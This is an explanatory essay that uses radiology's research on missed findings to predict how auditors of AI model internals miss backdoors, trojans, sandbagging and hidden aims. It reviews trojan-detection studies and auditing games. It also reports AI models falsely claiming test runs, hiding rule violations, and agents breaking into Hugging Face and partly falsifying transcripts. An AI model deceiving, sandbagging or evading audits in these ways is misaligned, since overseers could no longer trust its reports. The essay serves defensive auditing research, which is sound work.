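# Missed findings in radiology and what they predict for people who inspect AI models' internals

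## What is an auditor of model internals looking for, and how can the search fail?

Today's large AI models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose settings come from training on data. Nobody writes the rules a network ends up following, so its developers cannot tell what it will do in every situation, and tests cover only the situations somebody thought of. Some people therefore inspect the arithmetic itself. An *auditor* is a person who inspects a model for a *hidden problem*, a harmful behaviour or aim that ordinary use of the model does not reveal. Examples include deception and *backdoors*, or trojans, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. An AI system that does the inspecting is an *AI auditor*.

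Radiologists, the doctors who diagnose from X-rays and scans, have a job similar to an auditor's. They search images, most of which show nothing wrong, for small signs of disease, and they sometimes miss a visible sign. Since the 1970s, experimenters have measured how often this happens and studied why. Auditing is a far younger field with few such measurements, so we can use radiology to predict where auditors will go wrong, but those predictions still need to be tested on auditors.

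### What is on the screen

When a network processes an input, each of its internal units produces a number, called the unit's *activation*. A language model reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token produces thousands of activations in every layer of the network. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that people can't interpret these activations as raw lists of numbers. The auditor therefore needs software that makes them readable. A *view* is any single display that the auditor opens, whether an image, a chart or a list of text examples.

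One widely used tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations *h* as a weighted sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *b* is a constant, the *d*'s are the patterns and the *f*'s are their weights. Training pushes nearly all the weights to zero for any given token, so only a few patterns are active at once. With luck, each pattern stands for one recognisable thing, and researchers then call it a *feature*. The features come without names, so a person or another model has to look at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guess what those passages have in common. Some things the network represents get no feature at all.

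Auditors usually see a feature as a label above a column of text excerpts, with the words on which it is most active in colour. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of tests on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, describes feature 96697, labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". It was active on words such as "dishonest" while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them.

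Auditors can inspect networks that process images with *feature visualization*. The software starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the activation of a chosen unit or feature. A unit that responds to dogs tends to produce a collage of snouts and ears.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describe a model's activations in prose. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The two train together, and the verbalizer gets more reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. The auditor clicks on a token in a transcript and reads a few paragraphs about what the model was representing at that point. These paragraphs can be wrong. For example, when the transcript contains a passage about a historical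 dynasty, they may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims which recur across neighbouring tokens are more often true, so they read for recurring themes.

None of these views would label a backdoor as such. Suppose someone has trained a road-sign classifier to report a speed limit whenever a small yellow sticker is present. The feature visualization for "speed limit" might then contain some yellow squares among the circles and digits, and the auditor would have to recognize them as odd. In a language model, the trace might be a feature for which the excerpts that activate it most strongly share only a strange string of characters. An auditor who also has an earlier version of the model can narrow the search. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, describes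 comparing a model before and after a problematic round of extra training and selecting the features whose activations differ most. Someone still has to judge each feature on the resulting short list.

### Who looks, with what tools, and for how long

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model that the company described in September, gives a detailed recent account of such a search. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model.) Automatic monitoring of behaviour first flagged some transcripts as concerning, most of them from an early snapshot of the model. An AI auditor built on Claude then used a natural language autoencoder to search these transcripts for places where the decoded activations differed from what the model had written. Claude grouped the findings into patterns of behaviour, and humans reviewed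 the groups.

One finding shows what a sign of deception can look like. In a coding session with no means of running code, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and offered two candidate strategies. In its closing notes, it claimed that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although there had been no runs. The decoded text at those words contradicted the claim, reading in part "never actually ran it in the session". Anthropic lists ten such patterns, including leaving out a caveat that the model represents as important and treating a user's approval as given when it was not. It judged none of them a sign of significant misalignment.

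Anthropic does not say how many hours this work took. Its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview gives more detail about time, but only for the alignment assessment as a whole. Anthropic reports that the assessment took "many hundreds of hours of expert time", which included reading transcripts and running behavioural tests as well as inspecting internals with sparse autoencoders, verbalizers and other methods. Before staff could use the model as an agent inside the company, a team from the alignment, interpretability and security groups also had 24 hours to check it. The team ran about a dozen light checks in parallel, most of them on behaviour. These checks did not catch the most worrying behaviours, which came to light later in monitored internal use. Anthropic explains this partly by the rarity of the worst behaviours, since it takes a great many transcripts to see one, and partly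 by the short deadline, which draws attention to blatant failures.

In both cards, much of the inspection started from an episode in which the model's visible behavior already looked bad. For instance, when earlier versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then hid it, analysts examined the activations and found that features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion had been active at the time. A doctor would call this diagnosis, the close examination of a patient who already has a lump, whereas screening checks people with no symptoms. The closest equivalent to screening in the April work was an automatic pipeline that, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, flagged training transcripts in which a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile.

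Anthropic has kept up the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists a white-box section in the November card too. Elsewhere, auditors may not get access to internals at all. In July 2026, AI agents in a test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. According to Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, they worked from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, some of which the agents had partly falsified. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation" and "interpretability" and found neither. The model was no longer available for anyone to query.

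Outside evaluators' access to AI models is changing slowly. Apollo Research complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version shortly before release. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes six weeks on site, but the subject is OpenAI's own evaluations of model behaviour.

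### The radiologist's version of the task

A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman who has no symptoms. It normally consists of two views of each breast, one from above and one at an angle from the side, which the radiologist compares with images from earlier years. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the signs to look for: a dense mass that may have spikes at its edge, tiny specks of calcium, an area denser than its counterpart in the other breast, and a slight pulling of the tissue out of its usual pattern. Many of these signs are hard to tell from normal anatomy. Most areas of asymmetry are harmless, and between 9% and 38% of cancers show up in only one of the two views, where they are easy to mistake for overlapping tissue. Radiologists give some regions too little attention so regularly that the regions have nicknames, such as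 "No-man's land" for the clear space behind the gland.

Chotai and colleagues cite an estimate that radiologists misdiagnose 10–30% of breast cancers on screening mammograms. They also report that nearly half of missed cancers are visible on the earlier images once someone knows where to look.

An auditor has more to inspect than a radiologist and is less able to confirm what they find. A mammogram is a small, fixed set of images, whereas an auditor could open a view for every feature at every token of every transcript and never finish. Computed tomography (CT), which images the body in thin slices, is a closer match. Taylor (2017), in *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology*, shows one chest scan with 3,184 images and concedes that no radiologist can give each of them adequate attention. In radiology, a biopsy or a tumour that appears a year later shows who was right. An auditor who concludes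 that a model privately suspected it was being tested has no equivalent check because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can observe the model's underlying beliefs. They check their tool indirectly, for instance by making test inputs more realistic and seeing whether the decoded signs of suspicion become rarer, as they should. Researchers mainly get round this problem by running experiments in which they plant the fault themselves.

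### Three kinds of miss

A missed cancer leaves no record of how the radiologist missed it, and asking the radiologist does not help much. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which people looked at a scene for three seconds and then clicked on twelve places where they thought their eyes had rested. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked.

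Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and their colleagues learned more by recording eye movements. Gaze moves in jumps, about four a second, with a short stop, or *fixation*, after each. In a study of radiologists searching chest X-rays for lung nodules (small round spots that may be cancer), Kundel, Nodine and Carmody sorted the missed nodules by where and how long the radiologists had looked. About 30% were *search errors*, in which the radiologist's gaze never landed on the nodule. Another 25% were *recognition errors*, in which the gaze rested on the nodule briefly and moved on. The remaining 45% were *decision errors*, in which the radiologist looked at the nodule for a long time or repeatedly but did not report it. Wu and Wolfe find similar proportions in several other studies.

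So in that experiment, people had looked directly at most of the nodules they missed. If auditing works similarly, a record that an auditor opened the right view is weak evidence that the auditor would have caught the problem.

Each kind of miss has a counterpart in an audit. In a search error, the auditor never opens the view that would have revealed the problem, perhaps because monitoring did not flag the transcript, or because the feature was two-hundredth on a list and the auditor read only the first fifty. If the sparse autoencoder has no feature for the problem, that is a limit of the instrument, like a tumour that does not show on X-ray, and it would be unfair to blame the auditor. In a recognition error, the auditor glances at a column of excerpts, gets the impression that the feature has to do with computer code, and moves on without noticing that the fourth excerpt contains the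 trigger. In a decision error, the auditor notices something, considers it and dismisses it. Auditors who use natural language autoencoders always have a reason to dismiss what they notice, because they know that these tools produce false details. A decoded sentence about hiding something from a grader could be a discovery or another false detail.

I can only guess which kind of error will be most common in audits, but research on CT offers a hint. In *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules*, 13 radiologists read 40 lung scans with artificial nodules 5 millimetres across embedded in them. According to Wu and Wolfe, the readers' gaze covered an average of only 26% of the lung tissue, but that area contained 75% of the nodules. Skipping most of the material is part of expertise, and it works when the expert knows where targets tend to be. Wu and Wolfe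 suspect that moving from single X-rays to stacks of slices raises the share of search errors and lowers the share of decision errors, but they say the right studies have yet to be done. An audit has far more views than a CT scan has slices, and auditors have had much less chance to learn where hidden problems tend to be, so I expect search errors to make up an even larger share in audits.

The sorting into search, recognition and decision errors is cruder than the names suggest. A single viewing-time cut-off, which Taylor gives as 0.48 seconds, separates recognition errors from decision errors. Any missed spot viewed for longer counts as a decision error, including, in Taylor's own definition, cases in which the radiologist simply failed to see it as abnormal. A long look does not prove that the radiologist made a decision, and the textbook chapter *Visual Search* describes regions of prolonged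 viewing as only "presumably" the sites of decisions. The boundary between looking and not looking is also imprecise, because people can see things slightly to the side of where their gaze rests. One of Kundel's studies put the useful radius for finding nodules at 3.5 degrees of visual angle. In another experiment, with exposures of 0.3 seconds, detection had fallen by half at 5 degrees. If researchers assume a wider field, some search errors become recognition errors even though the radiologist did nothing different.

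A time limit would mean even less for an auditor. Reading ten excerpts takes many seconds whether or not the auditor notices anything, and a view may stay open while the auditor does something else. An AI auditor has no gaze to record, although a log could at least show which activations it decoded. To distinguish a failure to notice something from a wrong dismissal, the auditor (human or AI) would have to record at the time what looked odd and why they dismissed it.

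### Scoring a searcher

Comparing searchers, or the same searcher under different conditions, requires cases with known answers and two numbers. The *hit rate*, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real targets that the searcher reports, and the *miss rate* is 100% minus the hit rate. The *false alarm rate* is the share of clean cases in which the searcher wrongly reports a target. Both the hit rate and the false alarm rate are needed because a radiologist who calls every mammogram suspicious has a hit rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

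Signal detection theory separates how well a searcher can tell the cases apart from how ready the searcher is to say yes. It assumes that each case produces some amount of evidence in the searcher's mind, that this amount follows a bell curve for clean cases and a second bell curve of the same width, shifted upwards, for cases with a target, and that the searcher reports a target whenever the evidence exceeds some threshold. *Discrimination*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

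d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For a searcher with 70% hits and 20% false alarms, z(0.7) is 0.52 and z(0.2) is −0.84, which gives a d′ of about 1.37 and a c of about 0.16. A d′ of zero would mean the searcher was guessing. The small positive c means the searcher leans slightly towards answering "clean".

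If the same searcher becomes stricter and d′ stays the same, hits and false alarms both fall. At a 5% false alarm rate, the hit rate drops to about 39%. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the *ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve*. A guesser's curve is the diagonal, and better discrimination bends the curve towards the corner where all targets are hits and there are no false alarms. Two auditors with very different hit rates may be on the same curve and differ only in how strict they are.

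Telling auditors to report anything faintly suspicious could prevent some decision errors, but it would also cause more false alarms. It would not directly help them find problems in a view that nobody opened.

How much we should trust a report also depends on *prevalence*, the share of inspected cases that contain a target. The table covers 10,000 cases.

| Prevalence | Hit rate / false alarm rate | Targets found | Targets missed | False alarms | Share of reports that are right |
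|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% / 20% | 3,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 78% |
| 1% | 70% / 20% | 70 | 30 | 1,980 | 3% |
| 1% | 39% / 5% | 39 | 61 | 495 | 7% |

The searcher in the first two rows of the table is equally good in both. At 50% prevalence, a report of a problem is right about 78% of the time. At 1%, it is right about 3% of the time, because the false alarms now come from 9,900 clean cases. The searcher in the last row is stricter, which roughly doubles the chance that a report is right but also doubles the number of missed targets. More than 99% of "clean" verdicts are correct at 1% prevalence, but someone who declared every case clean without looking would be right 99% of the time. The table also holds the two rates fixed as targets become rare, whereas real searchers change their behaviour.

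Nobody knows the prevalence of hidden problems in AI models, and it depends on what counts as a case. If each transcript is a case, the prevalence can be tiny. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups by earlier versions of Mythos Preview in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. If the true rate were one in a million, the searcher with 70% hits and 20% false alarms would produce almost 300,000 false reports for each correct one. Even at a prevalence of 1%, an auditor who kept the 70% hit rate and wanted half of all reports to be right would have to cut false alarms to 0.7%, which requires a d′ of about 3.

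## How often do people find a problem planted in a network?

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in ResNet-50, a standard network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. They then tested whether pictures generated from the network helped 1,000 participants work out what triggered the trojans.

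### Twelve triggers and a thousand people

The triggers came in three types, with four of each. A *patch* trigger was a small image placed somewhere in the photograph. When the patch was a smiley emoji, for example, the network labeled the photograph "bullfrog". A *style* trigger was a texture, such as jaguar fur or wood grain, in which software repainted the whole photograph. A *natural feature* trigger was an ordinary object already in the scene, such as a fork, which made the network label the photograph "cicada". Half of the patches and styles worked on any photograph, and the other half worked on only one class. A green star, for instance, made the network label a wallet "orangutan".

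Casper and colleagues planted the trojans by altering about one training image in 3,000 for patches and styles, relabelling about one in 1,500 for each object, and training the network for two more rounds. The patches then worked on 92–98% of test images and the styles on 82–100%, but the objects on only 31–43%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points, and no one could have inferred from that drop that forks were a trigger.

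Nine methods then generated pictures from the network, without access to any image that contained a trigger. Four were versions of feature visualization, which used two ways of building the image and aimed each either at the output neuron for the trojan's target class (the unit whose activation is the network's score for "cicada", for example) or at ten neurons further inside the network. The other five searched for something that pushes the network towards the target class whatever else is in the photograph, and they differed mainly in how they kept the result from becoming meaningless noise. Two of these, called *robust feature-level adversaries*, used an image generator, which tends to produce recognisable things. Another, SNAFUE, took such synthetic patches and looked up real images that have a similar effect on the network. Each method made 100 pictures for each trojan, and the researchers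 kept the ten that scored best.

The participants were contractors in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one method, and the tenth saw those from all nine. For each trojan, a participant looked at the pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options resembled the trigger in colour or meaning. Casper and colleagues excluded the answers of anyone who failed an attention check.

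No single method brought participants to 50%. The best four were the two robust feature-level adversaries, SNAFUE, and one of the two kinds of output-neuron visualization. The other kind did badly, as did TABOR, an older method for reconstructing triggers. The group that saw everything did best, but its lead was small enough that it could be chance. With 100 people per group, the standard error on a single trojan is up to 5 percentage points, so small differences between methods mean little. It was much clearer that no method reliably helped people find styles.

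Pictures of inner neurons did worse than pictures of the output neuron, which matters for auditors because much of what they look at comes from inside the network. Casper and colleagues offer two explanations. A network probably recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, which no picture of a single neuron would show, and a set of ten neurons brings in many features unrelated to the trojan. Their method of choosing neurons may also have contributed. They doubled each neuron's activation on ordinary validation images and kept the ten that most raised the target class's score. A neuron that responds only to the trigger has an activation close to zero on images without it, so doubling that activation changes almost nothing. The selection could therefore have missed the most informative neurons, which would be a search error made before any participant saw a picture.

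### Specialists without a list

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, invited other researchers to beat the benchmark's record of 49% under the same rules, with a new group of 100 contractors for each entry. A team led by Jieun Yun beat it with an improved version of one of the robust feature-level adversaries. Their method compared the trojaned network with a clean one and favoured patches that the trojaned network confused in unusual ways.

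The new methods failed on styles too. The runner-up, FEUD, reconstructs a trigger, describes it in words and then uses an image generator to redraw it more realistically. Its developers designed it mainly for patches, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) acknowledges that it struggled with the other types, especially styles. The competition report by Casper and colleagues does not settle whether current techniques cannot portray a style or crowd workers cannot recognise one.

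A second challenge was more like an audit. The same network contained four other natural feature trojans whose triggers the organisers had kept secret, and entrants could look for them by any means. Teams had no list of options and only one guess per trojan. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five teams in the published results found all four, two found three, and one found only the spoon. Together they got 15 of 20 guesses right, a far higher rate than the crowd workers achieved when choosing from a list.

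There are three reasons to be careful with that 75%. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the contest's web page, lists "five successful entries", and the prize money went only to correct guesses, so an unknown number of teams may have tried and given up. The entrants also seem to have known which class each secret trojan led to, since the organisers describe only the triggers as revealed afterwards. One of the two perfect scores came from Angus Nicolson's TextCAVs, which ranks words instead of drawing pictures. It ranks them by how much more sensitive the suspect network is to them than a clean network is, and an outside auditor may have no clean version to compare with.

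The team that found only the spoon wrongly proposed boxing gloves as the trigger for "punching bag". Boxing gloves probably push a network towards that answer, because they appear in many photographs of punching bags. The team had mistaken a real association for the planted one. An auditor of any large model will come across thousands of such associations, nearly all of them harmless.

### Was the trigger in the picture at all?

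When radiologists go back to the earlier images of a missed cancer, they can see it in nearly half of cases once they know where to look. In those cases, the original reader missed visible evidence. In the others, no reader could have done better with that image. Anyone deciding whether to train auditors or build better tools needs to know how many of the problems missed in audits fall into each group.

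In the crowd survey, the eight options for patches and styles were themselves images, so every participant saw the true trigger next to the pictures from the network. This is more like re-reading an old mammogram with the tumour marked than like screening. If people still cannot match the two, the most likely explanation is that the trigger is not recognisable in the pictures, which would mean the tools caused most of the failure on styles.

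Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, one of the competition teams, found that when they generated an image to maximize a class's score, the class's strongest ordinary features tended to crowd out subtler ones such as trojans. An image generated for "cicada", for example, fills up with cicadas, and the trigger, a fork, disappears. Changing the objective helped only partly.

Another family of tools, *saliency maps*, highlights the pixels in a particular photograph that most influenced the network's answer. Casper and colleagues made the task easier for 16 of these tools by running them on photographs that already contained a patch trigger. They measured how well the highlighted area matched the patch, and compared the results with those of a simple edge detector, which marks outlines in the photograph and uses no information about the network. Most of the tools struggled to beat the edge detector.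 Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn and records how the answer changes, did so consistently.

How well the maps do depends partly on how they are scored. Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023), in *SPADE*, planted patches in a ResNet-50 in much the same way but scored each map only on how it ranked the pixels. Averaged over ten tools, a pixel inside the patch outranked one outside it about 91% of the time. Casper and colleagues had used correlation, which also penalises a map for faint highlighting spread over the rest of the photograph. So the maps often highlight roughly the right place, but with a lot of stray highlighting elsewhere. Both experiments started with a photograph containing the trigger, which is what an auditor is trying to find.

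Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, took the human out of the experiment and asked whether a faulty network's displays differ measurably from a normal network's. They had 12 normal copies of ResNet-50, which differed only in the random numbers used to start training, and 24 abnormal ones. For each display they calculated an anomaly score:

*A* = (average distance between the suspect network's display and the normal networks' displays) ÷ (average distance among the normal networks' displays)

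The distance came from a measure of image similarity that agrees well with human judgement. A tool counted as detecting a faulty network if that network's average score over 50 photographs was higher than every normal copy's. All five tools caught nearly all of the ten networks with drastic abnormalities, most of which also had visibly lower accuracy. The tools did much worse on the other 14 networks, which behaved oddly only on certain inputs.

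| Tool | Backdoor (6 networks) | Trained with class number printed on some images (4) | Trained on blurred faces (1) | One class missing from training (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caricatures (a kind of feature visualization) | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Denain and Steinhardt designed the test to be easy. Real networks differ from each other in far more than their starting numbers, and half of the backdoors were planted by contaminating 30–50% of the training data. When a tool fails this test, its displays give a person little evidence of the problem. Success proves less, because a person may not be able to interpret a difference that a computer can measure.

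The results for integrated gradients, a saliency map, depended heavily on the input. It detected only one of the six backdoored networks when tested on 50 ordinary photographs. But when Denain and Steinhardt gave it a mixture of ordinary photographs and photographs containing the trigger, its anomaly scores separated the two almost perfectly. A saliency map describes how the network handles a particular image, so it may show nothing unusual if that image lacks the trigger. Caricatures flagged all six backdoored networks from ordinary photographs, but in most layers they barely distinguished photographs containing the trigger from those without it. An auditor using them might learn that something is wrong with the network without learning what it is.

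All this assumes that nobody has tampered with the display, but a network's builder can also design it so that its feature visualizations mislead.

Even an accurate picture of what activates a neuron can be hard to use, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as parts of cars and cats' paws, and its picture mixes them together. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested how much this hampers people. They took 100 photographs that a clean network had misclassified and marked two regions in each, one that supported the correct class and one that supported the network's wrong answer. Volunteers saw a feature visualization of the neuron for one of the two classes, without the class name, and had to say which region would activate that neuron. The 24 volunteers completed 746 of these tasks. With standard pictures, they chose the right region 56.7% of the time, chose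 the wrong one 20.4% of the time and otherwise said they could not decide. When the researchers removed the connections that did not matter for the photograph before generating the picture, the success rate rose to 69.8%, partly because volunteers were undecided less often and partly because they were right more often when they did decide. A saliency map determined which region counted as right, so the experiment partly tests whether two displays agree. Still, people clearly got some information from the pictures, and they got more when the pictures mixed in fewer unrelated things.

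### Why the survey is probably an upper bound

The people in the crowd survey knew that there was a trojan, and the researchers had already pointed each tool at the trojan's target class. An auditor with the same network but without this help would have to go through pictures for all 1,000 classes. Only 16 of those classes were targets, including those of the four secret trojans, which is a prevalence of 1.6%.

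Participants also chose from a list of eight options. If everyone who failed to recognise the trigger had guessed at random, one in eight of them would have been right, and the record of 49% would mean that about 42% recognised it. Real guesses are less random. Casper and colleagues suspect that some uninformative pictures scored well by coincidence. TABOR's images for style triggers looked like noise, but the noise may have resembled the correct option slightly more than the others.

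Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much a short list helps. Suppose each option produces some amount of evidence, the true trigger produces more on average, and people choose the option with the most. With eight options, 49% correct then corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3, close to that of the searcher in the earlier example with 70% hits and 20% false alarms. The same d′ would give about 14% correct with 100 options and 3% with 1,000. An auditor who has to think of the trigger unaided is in effect choosing from a very long list. The true decline would be less steep, because a long list would include many options that nobody would take seriously, whereas the wrong answers in the survey were similar to the right one. The calculation also treats all trojans as equally hard, which they were not.

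The survey also didn't include any clean networks, so it has no false alarm rate. Participants could not answer that there was nothing to find. The faults may also have been easier to find than natural ones because, as Casper and colleagues point out, planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response.

On the other hand, contractors answering a questionnaire have little time and no training in reading these pictures, and the results on the secret trojans suggest that specialists can do better. With triggers of this kind, an auditor can also test a specific suspicion, so a false alarm does little harm. Someone who suspects forks can paste a fork into a few hundred photographs and count how many the network classifies as cicadas, which is quicker and cheaper than a biopsy. The pictures only have to suggest the right idea, but in the survey the researchers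 had already supplied it as one of the eight options.

### AI auditors and language models

A problem hidden in a large language model is more likely to be a habit or an aim than a fixed link between an object and a label, and the auditor may be another AI. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models to test such auditors by training one of 14 behaviours into each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some of the models flatter every user, some slightly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers. Each behaviour appears in four models because the researchers combined two ways of teaching it (example conversations, or invented documents describing the behaviour) with two ways of training the model not to confess.

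The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten predictions, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
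|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the target write the user's next message, with helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's reply, with helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

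The best tools in this table are black-box tools, which need only the model's inputs and outputs. Tools that work on internals had mixed results. They helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On models taught by example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the internal tools made the agent slightly worse than with chat alone. The most useful internal tools were *activation oracles*, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and one form of steering. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average.

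The tools' usefulness varied widely by behaviour. One model had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. With chat alone, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, started asking about policy, and succeeded in 8. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14. None of the internal tools helped with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. The sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle drew their activations from 50 general-purpose prompts, and a behaviour that depends on who is asking may leave no trace in those. If so, this is the same problem integrated gradients had with ordinary photographs.

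Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents could fail even when a tool turned up good evidence. One reason is that agents often did not use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it, which is largely why adding a helper made such a difference. Another is that some agents relied too heavily on a noisy tool. Those that read the Petri summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them spent those questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Computer marks on mammograms can draw a radiologist's attention away in a similar way.

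The last reason is that agents saw relevant evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis from it, which has no exact counterpart among Kundel's three kinds of miss. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, about as direct a clue as such a tool can give, but the agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding. Another model became peppier as a conversation went on, and agents mistook this for flattery even though the Petri summaries described it outright. A radiologist looking at a nodule already knows what a nodule is, whereas these agents had to come up with the category as well as recognise an example of it.

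*Discovering backdoor triggers*, a LessWrong post, is about finding a language model's backdoor trigger with sparse autoencoders. The top two features concerned fruit and agricultural harvests, and a commenter asks how easily anyone could get from those to a sentence that sets off the backdoor. The model's trained response also mentioned fruit, so the features might have reflected the response rather than the trigger.

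The 58% figure is generous because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent had ten guesses, so there was no penalty for false alarms, as in the crowd survey. Narrow extra training may also leave clearer traces in the activations than a problem that develops gradually. But the figure may be too low for newer agents, since the one tested was a small model that is now more than a year old. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between evidence and conclusions to narrow as agents improve.

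### Human teams, clean models and problems nobody planted

Controlled studies of people reading feature displays from language models are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from auditing games, in which a human team investigates models that another team has prepared. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 game in which three of four teams found that a model had a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in its reward. Teams did much worse in a later game, which is especially informative because it included models with no planted problem.

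Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team of three or four people five language models. Two of them were *sandbagging*, or performing below their real ability on certain tests, unless the input contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but an opposing team had given them distracting habits, such as using double negatives or switching between languages. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three clean models, so they classified one of the five correctly. Coin flips would have got 2.5 right on average.

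The auditors had relied heavily on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and the decoys looked suspicious by both methods. Their one tool for reading activations was a set of *linear probes*, simple formulas trained to detect deception from a model's internal state. The probes correctly identified one of the sandbaggers, but they also reacted to the decoys' double negatives, and the team found them hard to interpret and did not know how far to trust them. The team found the missed sandbagger after a further 80 person-hours, in which they could also retrain the models, but this brought their total to only two correct out of five.

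The team tried sparse autoencoders only after learning the answers. The method then showed some promise, as did several others, but Taylor and colleagues say this is weak evidence that it would have worked during the game. The game involved only one team and a few models, so it can't be used to estimate a reliable hit rate or false alarm rate. It does show that a competent team with weeks to work can err mostly by raising false alarms, a kind of error that neither the crowd survey nor *AuditBench* could detect.

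Tools that reveal planted problems may not help with problems that arise on their own. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?*, using odd behaviours that they found in ordinary use. For instance, the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers that a short program could return. It did so in 26 of 30 attempts when the program's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". An AI predictor read the original transcript and estimated whether a given edit like this would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also consult a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder.

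None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, even after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to find better prompts and settings for each tool. All three tools had helped auditors in earlier games with planted behaviours. Here, they made some of the predictors' answers better and others worse, and the gains and losses cancelled out.

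The task differs from an audit because the predictor already knew which behaviour to explain and had the full transcript. A tool could therefore help only by adding something the text did not show, whereas an auditor may need a tool just to notice that a behaviour exists. Still, Karvonen and colleagues identify a weakness that would matter in either case. The tools' outputs nearly always included both what the edit changed and the behaviour it affected, but hardly ever connected the two. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output made the causal link explicit in only 0.6% of cases. An auditor reading such output still has to guess the cause, then check it by changing the input and rerunning the model.

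## How much does rarity raise the miss rate, and why?

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America, so a radiologist may read a few hundred normal mammograms between one cancer and the next. In most of the experiments with planted problems, by contrast, every network had something wrong with it.

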